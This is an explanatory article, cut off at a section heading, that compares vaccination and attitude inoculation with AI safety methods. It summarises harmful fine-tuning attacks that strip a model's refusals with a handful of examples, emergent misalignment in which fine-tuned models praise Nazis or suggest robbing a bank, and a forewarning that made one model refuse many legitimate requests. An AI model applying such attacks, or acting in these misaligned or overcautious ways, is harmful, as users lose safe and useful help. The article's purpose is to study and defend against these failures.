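# Vaccination and Immunization Metaphors in AI Safety Training

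## What a vaccine does, and what fine-tuning does to a language model

Several methods for training safer AI systems take their names from vaccination. Researchers describe "immunizing" a language model against people who would retrain it to do harm, and "inoculating" it against picking up bad habits from its training data. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues; chatbots run on such models. The methods named after vaccination mostly concern fine-tuning, in which someone takes a model that has already been through this first round of learning and trains it further on a smaller, chosen dataset.

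The names "vaccine" and "immunization" imply that exposure to a threat produces resistance to it. A vaccine exposes the body to a harmless form of a threat, and the body's response protects it against later encounters. Psychologists used the same idea in attitude inoculation, a technique for resisting persuasion, before anyone applied it to language models. Whether anything similar happens inside a model depends on how vaccines and training each work, and ordinary training seems at first to be a poor fit.

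### Five features of vaccination

*Principles of Vaccination* (Wodi and Morelli, 2021), a chapter of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's handbook for health workers, defines an antigen as a substance that can stimulate the immune system. A vaccine delivers antigens without the disease. Five features of this process matter for the comparison with AI training.

1. A weakened or partial form of the threat. The measles vaccine descends from a virus that researchers isolated from a sick child in 1954 and then grew in tissue cultures, over and over, for almost ten years, until it had lost most of its power to cause illness. Other vaccines contain killed organisms, fragments of organisms or disarmed toxins. Weakening has a price, because the immune response is better the more closely a vaccine resembles the real organism.

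2. An active response by the recipient. The injected material protects nobody by itself. *Two centuries of vaccination* traces the steps: scavenger cells engulf the antigen and display pieces of it to T cells, which multiply and stimulate matching B cells, which in turn mature into cells that produce antibodies against that antigen.

3. Lasting memory. Some B and T cells persist long after the antigen has gone. Inactivated vaccines are weaker here. Their first dose usually only primes the immune system, and some need boosters.

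4. Specificity, with some cross-protection. Immunity generally covers one organism or a group of close relatives. Relatives can be useful: in 1796 Edward Jenner gave a boy material from cowpox lesions and showed that it protected him against smallpox, as *mRNA Vaccine Development in the Fight Against Zoonotic Viral Diseases* recounts. There is also a looser effect. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on the Development of Immune Memory Associated with Vaccination*, describe "trained immunity", in which a vaccine such as BCG (against tuberculosis) strengthens defenses against unrelated infections as well. It lasts from weeks up to a couple of years, where specific memory lasts years to decades.

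5. A later meeting with the real threat. Memory cells then multiply and produce antibodies quickly. Without this meeting there is nothing to protect against, and no test of whether the vaccine worked.

The word "inoculation" is older than "vaccination" and originally named a practice that lacked the first feature. People scratched dried matter from a smallpox patient's pustules into a healthy person's skin, which gave that person real smallpox. Lady Mary Wortley Montagu introduced the practice to the West in 1718, according to the short history in *Use of Protamine in Nanopharmaceuticals*.

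Some protections against disease do not work this way. A patient can receive ready-made antibodies from another person or an animal, which doctors call passive immunity. The protection is immediate but fades within weeks to months because the recipient's immune system has not learned to make the antibodies itself. Wodi and Morelli note that the received antibodies may also stop a live vaccine from multiplying, so that the recipient never develops immunity of their own. Quarantine and hygiene keep the person and the pathogen apart but leave the person as susceptible as before.

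The same distinctions apply to language models. Deleting harmful examples from a dataset is like hygiene. A separate filter that blocks a chatbot's dangerous answers is closer to borrowed antibodies, because the protection ends when somebody removes the filter. Both may work well, but the word "vaccine" fits a method only if exposure to the threat changes the model itself and that change still protects it later.

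### How a model learns from an example

A language model's behavior depends on its weights, usually billions of numbers that training adjusts. Given some text, the model uses these weights to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

In supervised fine-tuning, each example typically has a user's message and a target response that somebody wants the model to give. It may also have a system prompt, a standing instruction that a developer places before the conversation, such as a request to answer briefly. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the goal of the process as

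$$\underset{\Delta\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid [s_i, u_i];\, \theta + \Delta\theta\right)$$

Here θ stands for the existing weights and Δθ for the change that training makes to them. Each of the m examples has a system prompt s, a user message u and a target response a. The sum is the loss, which is higher when the model assigns lower probabilities to the target responses. With natural logarithms, an example adds about 4.6 to the loss if the model gives its target a probability of 1%, and about 0.1 if the probability is 90%.

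Training lowers the loss in small steps. The software takes a batch of examples, works out for every weight which direction of change would reduce the loss on that batch, and moves each weight slightly that way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L$$

The gradient ∇L gives those directions, and the learning rate η sets the size of each step. A fine-tuning run may need very few steps. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained their models once on 5,400 coding examples in batches of 128, which took 43 steps.

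Neither formula depends on whether a response is good. If the target is a recipe for poison, the gradient step makes the recipe more probable. A body does the opposite when exposed to the measles virus, producing antibodies against it. Ordinary fine-tuning on a harmful example makes a model more likely to produce harmful text, so exposure alone acts like an infection. To deserve the vaccine comparison, a method has to add something to the plain gradient step that turns exposure into resistance.

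In the formula, one such addition could go in the prompt. Training raises the probability of the response *given* the prompt, so the model learns something different when the same response follows a different system prompt. Inoculation prompting relies on this. During training, an added instruction requests the unwanted behavior, and the instruction is absent when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on several kinds of flawed data.

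In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of learning from target responses. A grader scores each answer, and the updates make high-scoring answers more probable. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) point out in the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that a single number carries far less information than a complete written answer. When the scores are based on people's judgments of the answers, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

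Developers use both supervised examples and RLHF for safety training, which teaches a model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. They do this in the alignment stage, before anyone else fine-tunes the model.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets a model be retrained with fewer computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. For a weight matrix W, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B and A, and the model then computes with W + BA, where BA is multiplied by a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, the setting Schreiber and Goldstein used, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so together they hold about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many as W.

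### An outsider retrains a safe model

In a harmful fine-tuning attack, someone fine-tunes a safety-trained model on harmful examples to remove its refusals or add a harmful skill. In 2023, Qi and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo by uploading only ten harmful instructions with harmful answers to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, at a cost of under $0.20. They then gave the model 330 prohibited requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers. The share of answers that received the worst possible grade rose from 1.8% before the attack to 88.8% after it. On Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights anyone could download, five gradient steps on ten examples raised the rate from 0.3% to 50%. With fifty examples, it reached 80%.

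The same experiments suggest that screening the uploaded data, an obvious precaution, may not be enough. Qi and colleagues wrote another ten examples that contained nothing toxic and only trained the model to call itself an "absolutely obedient agent" and comply cheerfully with innocent requests. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on them raised its rate of worst-grade answers from 0% to 87.3%. Even without an attacker, fine-tuning on Alpaca, a popular dataset of ordinary instructions, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8%.

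These are old models, and Qi and colleagues informed OpenAI before publishing, so the same uploads might fail today. But the weakness persists. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) lists later confirmations, including attacks that train only a LoRA adapter, and *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveys the attacks and proposed defenses.

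*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) sets out the attacker's position formally. The attacker's objective is ordinary fine-tuning with a harmful dataset in place of a harmless one:

$$\operatorname{argmin}_{\theta[t]} \; \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D_{\text{harmful}}} \, \mathcal{L}\left(M_{\theta[t]}(X), Y\right)$$

M is the model, X and Y are the prompts and target responses in the harmful dataset, and t is the number of training steps, up to the most the attacker can run. The paper assumes that this maximum is too small to train a comparable model from scratch, since an attacker who could do that wouldn't need someone else's model. It sets four conditions for a defense: harmful training should fail or take more steps than the attacker can run (resistance), the model should keep its abilities (stability), protection should extend to harmful data the defender never saw (generalization),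 and harmless fine-tuning should still work (trainability).

The defender's options depend heavily on where the attack takes place. On a commercial fine-tuning service, the attacker supplies data, but the company runs the training and can inspect the data, change the procedure or test the result. With open weights, which anyone can download and run, the attacker controls everything, including the learning rate, the loss function and even the model's architecture. The defender can act only before release. Of the five features of vaccination, this situation most closely reproduces the later encounter with the real threat.

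### A developer's own data teaches the wrong thing

The other problem arises without an intruder, when a developer fine-tunes a model on data that teaches it something useful but also an unwanted trait, such as a tendency toward flattery, dishonesty or malice. The developer wants the model to learn the useful part without acquiring the trait.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues showed how far an unwanted trait can spread by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. Their dataset paired 6,000 requests for Python help with answers that contained security holes. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the users in these examples never asked for insecure code, and the answers never warned them about it. Nothing in the data concerned politics, medicine or violence.

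The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly. In some answers, the model praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or lied about plain facts. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data.

Two comparison datasets helped to locate the cause. Models that trained on secure code did not develop the behavior, so coding practice alone was not responsible. In the other dataset the answers were still insecure, but the users asked for insecure code for educational purposes, and the broad misbehavior did not appear in the original tests. The insecurity of the code therefore could not be the whole explanation either. What the surrounding request implied about the assistant's conduct seemed to matter too, which is the observation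 that inoculation prompting later put to use. (Dubiński and colleagues have since found that the educational version hides some of the problem.)

Schreiber and Goldstein report that the often-repeated 20% rate of misaligned answers comes from eight questions that the original team picked afterwards because they showed interesting behavior. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. The lower figure is the better guide to how often such a model gives misaligned answers, although 6% is still a lot for a model fine-tuned only on Python code.

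Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and extended it to wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, one GPT-4o model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the insecure-code training on four models and scored their answers for alignment from 0 to 100, with higher scores being better. GPT-4.1 scored 93 before fine-tuning, 94 after secure code and 42 after insecure code. The newer Qwen3.5 scored 89, 84 and 54, so a small part of its drop came with fine-tuning of any kind. Both models were scored on the same eight hand-picked questions, which show the effect where it is easiest to see.

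Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. (Both of Costa and Vicente's Qwen models in this comparison are also above that size.) Schreiber and Goldstein measured the gap between the insecure-code and secure-code versions of the same model in how they completed 240 unfinished sentences. Given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, while the insecure-code version wrote about going after the person with a gun.

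They also found that the trait appears late in training. In one run with DeepSeek-V3.1, the model had acquired 93% of the insecure-coding skill by step 8 but showed no significant misalignment, so stopping there would have avoided the problem. So for some flawed datasets, a developer can train less instead of using a vaccine. The problem may also be less relevant to everyday fine-tuning, because Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment from natural, human-written data only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned.

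### What the defender can still change

Developers have very different options against an outside attack than against flaws in their own training data. If an attacker can fine-tune openly released weights, the developer has to prepare those weights before release and can't intervene afterwards. When the flawed data is their own, developers run the harmful training themselves, and can change the prompts, the model's internal values or the data while it happens. A defense against an attacker should keep the model from learning from the harmful data, whereas a developer with a flawed dataset still wants the model to learn from it.

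| Method | Problem it addresses | Who controls the training |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating damage during safety training, by making small deliberate changes (perturbations) to the model's internal values or weights | An outsider's harmful fine-tuning | The developer runs the alignment stage; on a fine-tuning service, the company also runs the later training, on the outsider's data |
| Preparing the weights so that harmful training makes slow progress | An outsider's harmful fine-tuning | The developer before release; with open weights, the attacker afterwards |
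| Inoculation prompting: requesting the unwanted trait in the training prompts and dropping the request in use | Flaws in the developer's own data | The developer throughout |
| Preventative steering: adding an internal signal for the unwanted trait during training and removing it afterwards | Flaws in the developer's own data | The developer throughout |

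## Attitude inoculation in psychology and its use on language models

McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, asked how a belief can withstand a convincing message, at a time when most psychologists who studied persuasion wanted to know what makes a message convincing. He assumed that people protect their beliefs mostly by avoiding arguments against them. Someone who has never heard a case against brushing their teeth is confident that they should brush, but has no practice in defending that belief. McGuire likened this person to someone raised in a germ-free environment, whose body has never fought an infection. By this analogy, a weakened version of the opposing case should stimulate the person's defenses, as a weakened virus does, and leave them better able to resist the full version later.

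Researchers now divide an inoculation treatment into two components, which *Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen et al., 2023) calls threat and refutational pre-emption. Threat makes people aware that others may attack their belief, either through an explicit warning or through the surprise of meeting counterarguments. Refutational pre-emption presents weak counterarguments and rebuts each one. The threat is supposed to motivate people to prepare a defense, and the rebuttals give them some material for it.

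### The truisms experiment

McGuire worked with "cultural truisms", beliefs so widely shared that people rarely hear them questioned. He used four about health: that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year, have a yearly chest X-ray and brush their teeth after every meal, and that penicillin has almost always been of great benefit. The 168 students in his study thought they were helping develop a test of analytic thinking, but the passages they read were the experimental treatment. Each passage was about 600 words long, and the students underlined the main point of each paragraph.

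A supportive passage gave two reasons for the belief, while a refutational passage gave two reasons against it and rebutted both. One refutational passage on yearly check-ups, for example, rebutted the objections that they would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialization among doctors. Another rebutted objections about hypochondria and about patients who put off seeing a doctor until their next appointment. The attack then presented two counterarguments at full strength, either the pair the student had seen rebutted or the other pair. Afterward, the students marked their agreement with each belief on a 15-point scale.

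Without any passages on a topic, the average was 12.44. After an attack, the averages were as follows.

| Passages read before the attack | Attack repeats the rebutted arguments | Attack uses new arguments |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.94 |
| Supportive only | – | 10.54 |
| Refutational only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Supportive, then refutational | 11.68 | 11.30 |
| Refutational, then supportive | 11.35 | 11.19 |

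Students who read only supportive passages and faced no attack afterwards averaged 13.48, the highest score in the study. When an attack followed, belief fell almost as far as if they had read nothing. McGuire thought that people paid little attention to arguments for something so obvious. Refutation alone protected the belief almost completely against the arguments it had rebutted but gave no protection against new ones. Combining supportive passages with refutation protected the belief reasonably well against both, which McGuire attributed to the counterarguments having shown students that they needed the supporting ones.

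The near-perfect score of 12.16 is weaker evidence for the vaccine analogy than it seems, because people who have been told why an argument is wrong can reject it without anything like an immune response. Resistance to new arguments would be better evidence, but refutation alone produced none in this experiment. Two earlier studies, one by McGuire alone and one with his colleague Demetrios Papageorgis, had found such resistance, but they left two days or a week between defense and attack. Here, students did everything in one two-hour session. McGuire suggested that people need time to think of support for a belief they have never had to defend. He also expected their motivation to do this to fade eventually, so that resistance would rise and then fall. A vaccine similarly takes time to work and may need a booster, but this experiment couldn't test whether resistance follows that pattern.

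The order of defense and attack also made no real difference. Some students read the defense after the attack instead of before it. When the defense was refutation alone and the attack used the same arguments it refuted, these students averaged 12.31, against 12.16 for those who read the refutation first. When the attack used different arguments, the averages were 9.62 and 9.96. If the defense worked like a vaccine, it should have worked better before the attack. McGuire suspected that the single session had hidden an effect of timing, which is possible, but the results fit ordinary rebuttal just as well.

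He also did not claim that his findings applied to all beliefs. People who hold a controversial opinion already know that others dispute it, so he expected supportive arguments to help them more, and thought they might avoid a refutational passage because it reminded them of the other side's case. Much of the later work has dealt with such contested topics.

### Replication and the size of the effect

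Fransen and colleagues repeated McGuire and Papageorgis's first experiment with 679 participants, all students in the Netherlands. They used two truisms, the benefits of antibiotics and the importance of investing in education. One group read counterarguments with rebuttals, another read supporting arguments, and a control group read nothing. The researchers measured everyone's beliefs then, and again after a strong attack on those beliefs two to seven days later.

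Belief fell by 1.40 points in the inoculated group, 2.40 in the supportive group and 2.22 in the control group. The main finding therefore held up, even with a delay between treatment and attack. The inoculated group's advantage over the control group in final belief was smaller, at 0.60 points on a 15-point scale (11.51 against 10.91), partly because the inoculated students had started slightly lower. For antibiotics alone, the inoculated group's fall in belief did not differ significantly from the control group's.

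The researchers also had trouble finding truisms. In their pilot test, none of McGuire and Papageorgis's original beliefs reached the required average of 13, and the researchers later excluded 188 participants who did not hold the two chosen beliefs strongly enough. If McGuire's germ-free condition matters, fewer beliefs may satisfy it now than in 1961.

A 2010 meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains found that inoculation had a positive effect overall. Fransen and colleagues, who include Rains, give the effect size as *f* = 0.21 compared with no treatment and 0.11 compared with supportive messages. For two groups of equal size, these figures correspond to differences of about 0.42 and 0.22 standard deviations. Inoculation usually helps somewhat, but its advantage over giving people good reasons is small. Only about half of the pooled studies compared inoculation with supportive messages,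 a comparison McGuire considered central. The meta-analysis could not include any of McGuire's own experiments because he had reported too few statistics.

### From particular claims to manipulation techniques

Inoculation can be passive, where people read someone else's rebuttal, or active, where they come up with their own. McGuire and Papageorgis tried both, and according to Fransen and colleagues, the average results were the same.

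Much recent work, often called "prebunking", has also changed what people learn to resist. McGuire's passages dealt with arguments against one belief, while technique-based treatments teach people to recognize methods used in many false claims, such as scapegoating or a false choice between two options. This approach is attractive for countering misinformation because nobody can rebut every false claim in advance.

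Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, describes two well-known examples from psychologists associated with Cambridge. In the online game *Bad News*, players produce misinformation using common manipulation techniques. In a field study on YouTube, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues ran 90-second videos about such techniques as ads before other videos. The campaign reached about 5.4 million users at roughly $0.05 per view, and viewers became better at identifying manipulative content. Komissarov takes the game as evidence that producing misleading content builds more resistance than passive exposure. This is hard to reconcile with the 1961 results, which were equal for reading and writing, though the tasks differ enough that both could be right.

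Fransen and colleagues object that these treatments leave out an essential part of McGuire's method, which was meant to make people think of arguments for a belief they already held. Lessons about techniques train people to spot a dishonest message, but someone can recognize that a message is manipulative and still be influenced by it. By this standard, the YouTube result shows that people got better at recognizing manipulation, but not that their beliefs became harder to change.

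### Better judgment or more distrust

People who have just learned about manipulation may start to distrust everything. An experiment that asks only about false headlines would count this as a success. Signal detection theory, a method for analyzing decisions under uncertainty, separates the two possibilities. Let H be the share of true claims that a person believes and F the share of false claims that the person believes. Then

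$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The first quantity, d′, measures discrimination, how well the person tells true from false. The second, c, measures response bias and rises as the person becomes more reluctant to believe anything.

Suppose someone believes 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones before a training course, and 60% and 20% afterward. Their belief in false claims has halved, but they are no better at telling true claims from false ones (d′ is 1.09 both before and after). They have become more suspicious of both (c has risen from −0.29 to +0.29).

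*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a reanalysis of inoculation games which found that they made players more skeptical but no better at telling true information from false. It also cites research in which lessons about emotionally manipulative language improved discernment only when combined with a reminder to consider accuracy.

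They designed their own treatment to avoid this problem. From 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages, they drew up a "playbook" of 13 groups of persuasion strategies, including appeals to fear and borrowed authority. They taught it along with a warning that a claim is not false just because it uses one of these strategies. In a trial with 749 US adults, belief in true claims was practically the same under every briefing, at 5.08 or 5.09 on a 7-point scale, so the treatment did not make people cynical. It didn't clearly make them more discerning either, since the gap between their ratings of true and false claims grew by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, a difference that was not statistically significant.

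A secondary measure, the area under the curve (AUC), was slightly more favorable, rising from 76% to 80%. AUC is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. The benefit was concentrated in unfamiliar claims, where the gap widened by 0.42 points, compared with 0.04 for familiar ones. This is useful because people can't check unfamiliar claims against what they know, but the result is modest for a treatment that included practice and feedback.

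### Training a model on labeled falsehoods

In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) cite McGuire and propose applying his idea to language models through fine-tuning. Their "vaccine" consists of false claims, each marked as false and paired with a correction. They recommend that these claims make up 5–10% of the training text and be stored separately so that no one mistakes them for facts. They also expect "booster" training as new falsehoods appear.

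They tested this on four small open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,611 false claims from fact-checkers and 30,609 ordinary question-and-answer pairs. The average rejection rate for 200 false claims not seen in training rose from 45.8% to 76.0%. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 40.1% to 52.5%. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about half a point.

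Larger doses had diminishing returns. In Mistral-7B, one of the models, a 2% dose raised rejection from 47.5% to 64.5%, a 5% dose to 79.0% and a 20% dose to 85.0%, but at the highest dose the MMLU score fell from 58.4 to 55.2. Training on health claims alone led to rejection of 84.2% of other health claims, 68.5% of science claims and 61.8% of political claims. Raza and colleagues interpreted this as partial protection against unfamiliar kinds of falsehood, which McGuire's refutation-only passages had not provided.

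The rejection test included only false claims, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. The researchers name over-refusal as a risk, but these results don't measure it. The gain on TruthfulQA is somewhat reassuring, though a habit of contradicting the user could also raise that score. The researchers compared the immunized models with the original ones but not with models fine-tuned on the ordinary questions alone, so it is unclear how much the false claims contributed.

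McGuire's theory has two components, threat and refutation. The corrections clearly correspond to refutation, but nothing corresponds to threat, because no part of the training warns the model that someone will try to change its answers. The exposure also differs from that in a vaccine. In ordinary fine-tuning terms, the falsehood is part of the prompt and the correction is the target response. Each gradient step makes the correction more probable, so the model learns the desired answer directly, without needing a separate defensive reaction. This may well be a good way to make models more truthful, but it is closer to teaching with worked examples than to immunization.

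### Warning a model before it judges a text

Other researchers put the inoculation in the prompt instead of changing the model's weights. In *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection*, Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2026) set out to make models better at recognizing disinformation. They worked with fact-checkers to build MALINT, a dataset of 1,600 news articles labeled for credibility and for five kinds of malicious intent, such as undermining trust in public institutions or promoting anti-scientific views.

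Modzelewski and colleagues use a two-step method. The model first reads a text together with descriptions of the five intents, decides which are present and explains why. It then receives the text again, along with its own analysis and a warning that the text may hide malicious intent, and judges whether the text is disinformation. Modzelewski and colleagues treat the warning as the threat in McGuire's theory and the analysis as the refutational pre-emption.

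They tested five models, each with three existing ways of prompting, on English news articles and social media posts. The average F1 score, which combines the share of disinformation a model catches with the share of texts it flags that are disinformation, rose from 0.716 to 0.778. The gain was larger on longer articles than on posts. Scores also rose, from 0.789 to 0.849, on texts published after the models' training data ended, so memorized articles can't explain that gain. The improvement was larger in six other languages, and in Estonian the score rose from 0.716 to 0.892. The method helped less where the original prompt already asked for careful reasoning. Adding it to the most elaborate of these prompts slightly lowered GPT-4o Mini's score on the MALINT articles, from 0.887 to 0.877.

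False positives lower a model's F1 score, but the score doesn't separate the ability to recognize disinformation from a tendency to label texts as disinformation. About half the texts in the multilingual test were disinformation, so a model that gave every text that label would have scored about 0.66. Some of the improvement could therefore come from applying the label more readily.

The method follows McGuire's theory less closely than its labels imply. McGuire's students saw weakened arguments before they met the strong version, whereas the model analyzes the full text it is about to judge, with no weakened version first and no later attack. The model also analyzes why someone might have written an article, which doesn't rebut the article's claims. Because the model's weights stay the same, all protection disappears when the prompt is removed, much like the temporary immunity from borrowed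 antibodies.

Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, came closer to testing McGuire's components separately. They gave five models 196 false notices, such as ones about a payment or a changed meeting place, each with a genuine counterpart. A model first rated how credible a notice was. It then received simulated tools, such as one that sends a payment, and a user's request to act on the notice. Every model was tested under several conditions. In one, it also received a simple forewarning, which corresponds to threat alone. In two others, it received a full prebunk with a warning, misleading examples and refutations of them. The examples were written either as reports or as direct instructions like those in the notices. A control condition added unrelated text of similar length.

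| Model | Harmful actions: unrelated text | Harmful actions: forewarning | Harmful actions: prebunk (reports / instructions) | Genuine requests completed: no message → forewarning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 53% | 62% / 63% | 96% → 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 87% | 79% | 81% / 82% | 99% → 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 97% | 99% / 99% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 73% | 52% | 56% / 57% | 99% → 92% |
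| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29% | 7% | 16% / 11% | 89% → 48% |

The forewarning significantly reduced harmful actions in every model except Qwen3-14B. Neither prebunk did better than the forewarning on any model, so adding the refutations, which McGuire thought very important, brought no further benefit.

This is less surprising given the results in McGuire's own table. The models received notices that differed from the examples in the prebunks, and received them immediately afterward. Reading a refutation also didn't help McGuire's students when they met new arguments straight after it. McGuire's explanation was that people need time to work out their own arguments. A language model does nothing between prompts, so a delay couldn't help it in this way.

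Forewarning may make a model more distrustful in general. With a forewarning, Gemini-3.6-Flash carried out 22 percentage points fewer harmful actions, but also 41 points fewer legitimate ones. In a separate test of credibility ratings, Kanaan and colleagues measured bias and discrimination directly. On Llama, misleading examples raised the bias measure c by about 0.3 and left the AUC almost unchanged. A completely unrelated message had the same effect, so the content of the examples hardly mattered for that model. However, most of the machine-written "misinformation" in this test turned out to be true or impossible to verify, which weakens the result. On the deliberately false notices, all three messages improved discrimination, but models did not always act in line with their ratings. Without any defense, they acted on between 27% and 99% of the notices they had themselves rated untrustworthy.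 Fransen and colleagues had made a similar point about people, that recognizing a bad message is different from resisting it.

Guo and colleagues got a more encouraging result with their playbook, although they measured only ratings. GPT-4o-mini, playing various US adults, rated true claims 0.77 points above false ones without a briefing and 2.06 points above them with the full briefing, which both raised its ratings of true claims and lowered its ratings of false ones. The reminder that persuasion doesn't prove a claim false made a large difference for another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. When it was given the strategies without the reminder, its gap shrank from 0.88 to 0.44 points because it rated true claims lower.

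Fine-tuning had the largest effects on behavior. Kanaan and colleagues trained two of the models to refuse 249 false notices and take the correct action on 249 genuine ones. Control models were trained only on genuine notices. On 204 real attacks from fact-checking archives and fraudulent text messages, the control version of Llama took the harmful action 97.2% of the time, compared with 27.3% for the version trained on both kinds of notice. For Gemma-2-9B, the rates were 98.7% and 15.5%. Before fine-tuning, Llama's rate was 77.5%, so training only on genuine notices had made it more likely to take the harmful action. Raza and colleagues' comparison could not reveal this kind of effect.

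The defended Llama still completed 96.6% of genuine requests, while Gemma's rate fell from 99.3% to 83.9%. Much of the protection depended on first asking the models to rate each notice. Without that step, the defended Llama acted on 70.9% of the attacks, and the difference from the control models was no longer reliable across training runs. This defense worked best, but it has even less in common with McGuire's method than the one with labeled corrections does, because it trained the models to refuse to act rather than to write refutations.

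### An inoculation prompt contains no refutation

Inoculation prompting and McGuire's theory both use the term "inoculation", but inoculation prompting reverses the theory's central step. The target responses still show the unwanted trait at full strength. If the trait is writing insecure code, the prompt doesn't explain what is wrong with such code, and the response doesn't correct it.

A version of McGuire's experiment that worked like inoculation prompting would give students the full attack on yearly check-ups under the heading "For this exercise, argue that check-ups are a bad idea". The experimenter would then remove the heading and ask what the students believed. The experimenter would not weaken or rebut the arguments. The heading would only give the students a reason to treat the attack as a response to an instruction. The closest parallel in psychology is probably the game *Bad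 News*, where players write misinformation because the game asks them to. But the players are supposed to get better at spotting manipulation by others, whereas a developer who uses an inoculation prompt wants the model itself not to misbehave once the prompt is removed.

The sequence also differs. McGuire gave the treatment first and then tested it with a strong attack. An inoculation prompt accompanies the harmful material while the model trains on it, and the test is how the model behaves in ordinary use.

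## The conditions for calling a model immunized against harmful fine-tuning

The test of a defense against harmful fine-tuning by an outsider is the attack itself, so anyone who calls a model "immunized" has to specify which attack they mean, how long the attacker can keep it up, and how much harm counts as failure. Domenic Rosati and colleagues seem to have been the first to define such conditions formally, in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*. They worried that without agreed requirements, researchers might present defenses that ruined the model or failed against unseen attacks.

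### The attacker's budget and the defender's threshold

In this framework, the attacker has a training budget of T steps to fine-tune the model on harmful data. A function f measures how harmful the model is, for example by running its answers through a toxicity classifier. The defender accepts harmfulness up to a threshold φ, and the attack succeeds once f exceeds φ.

A strict defender sets the threshold φ at the original safe model's harmfulness before any attack. A looser standard requires only that the defended model end up less harmful than an undefended one after the same attack. Suppose an attack raises an undefended model's harmfulness from 0.05 to 0.75. A defended model that ends at 0.60 meets the looser standard, although its harmfulness is twelve times that of the original model. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* accepts the looser standard as an early research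 goal for difficult datasets, but not as the standard for an actual defense.

### Strong and weak resistance

Resistance comes in two strengths. With strong resistance, the model never passes the threshold, however long the attacker trains:

$$f\left(M^*_{\theta[t]}, D_{\text{harmful}}\right) \le \phi \quad \text{for every } t$$

M* is the immunized model, and t counts the steps of harmful training. With weak resistance, the model may pass the threshold eventually, but only after more steps than the attacker can afford. The printed formula for weak resistance is

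$$\max_{t} f\left(M^*_{\theta[t]}, D_{\text{harmful}}\right) \le \phi$$

This does not quite match the explanation. Read literally, it requires the highest harmfulness at any step to stay within the threshold, which is strong resistance again. The defender actually wants to maximize the number of steps. (The printed formula for strong resistance has a smaller slip: it covers only the steps within the budget T, while the text promises protection against an unlimited budget.) It is easier to state both conditions using the first step at which the attack succeeds:

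$$t_\phi = \min\left\{\, t : f\left(M^*_{\theta[t]}, D_{\text{harmful}}\right) > \phi \,\right\}$$

A model has weak resistance against an attacker with budget T if t_φ > T. It has strong resistance if no such step exists.

In an invented example with a threshold of 0.10, an undefended model crosses the threshold at step 50 of harmful training, and a defended model crosses it at step 2,000. An attacker limited to 1,000 steps succeeds with the undefended model but fails with the defended one, so the defense provides weak resistance against this attacker. An attacker with 10,000 steps succeeds with both, so neither model has strong resistance.

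The defense in this example makes the attack take 40 times as many steps, which may or may not be enough. Qi and colleagues' attack on Llama-2-7b-Chat took only five steps, so the same increase would bring it to 200, which is still a short training run.

Since an attacker with open weights controls the training, what matters is the smallest t_φ that any attack within the attacker's budget can achieve. The framework recommends testing learning rates from too low for the model to learn anything to high enough to ruin it. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the learning rate can change the number of steps a model needs to reach 60% accuracy on a test of hazardous biology knowledge. One defended version of Llama-3.1-8B had not reached that accuracy after 510 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but took about 66 steps at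 10⁻⁵.

### What a finite experiment can establish

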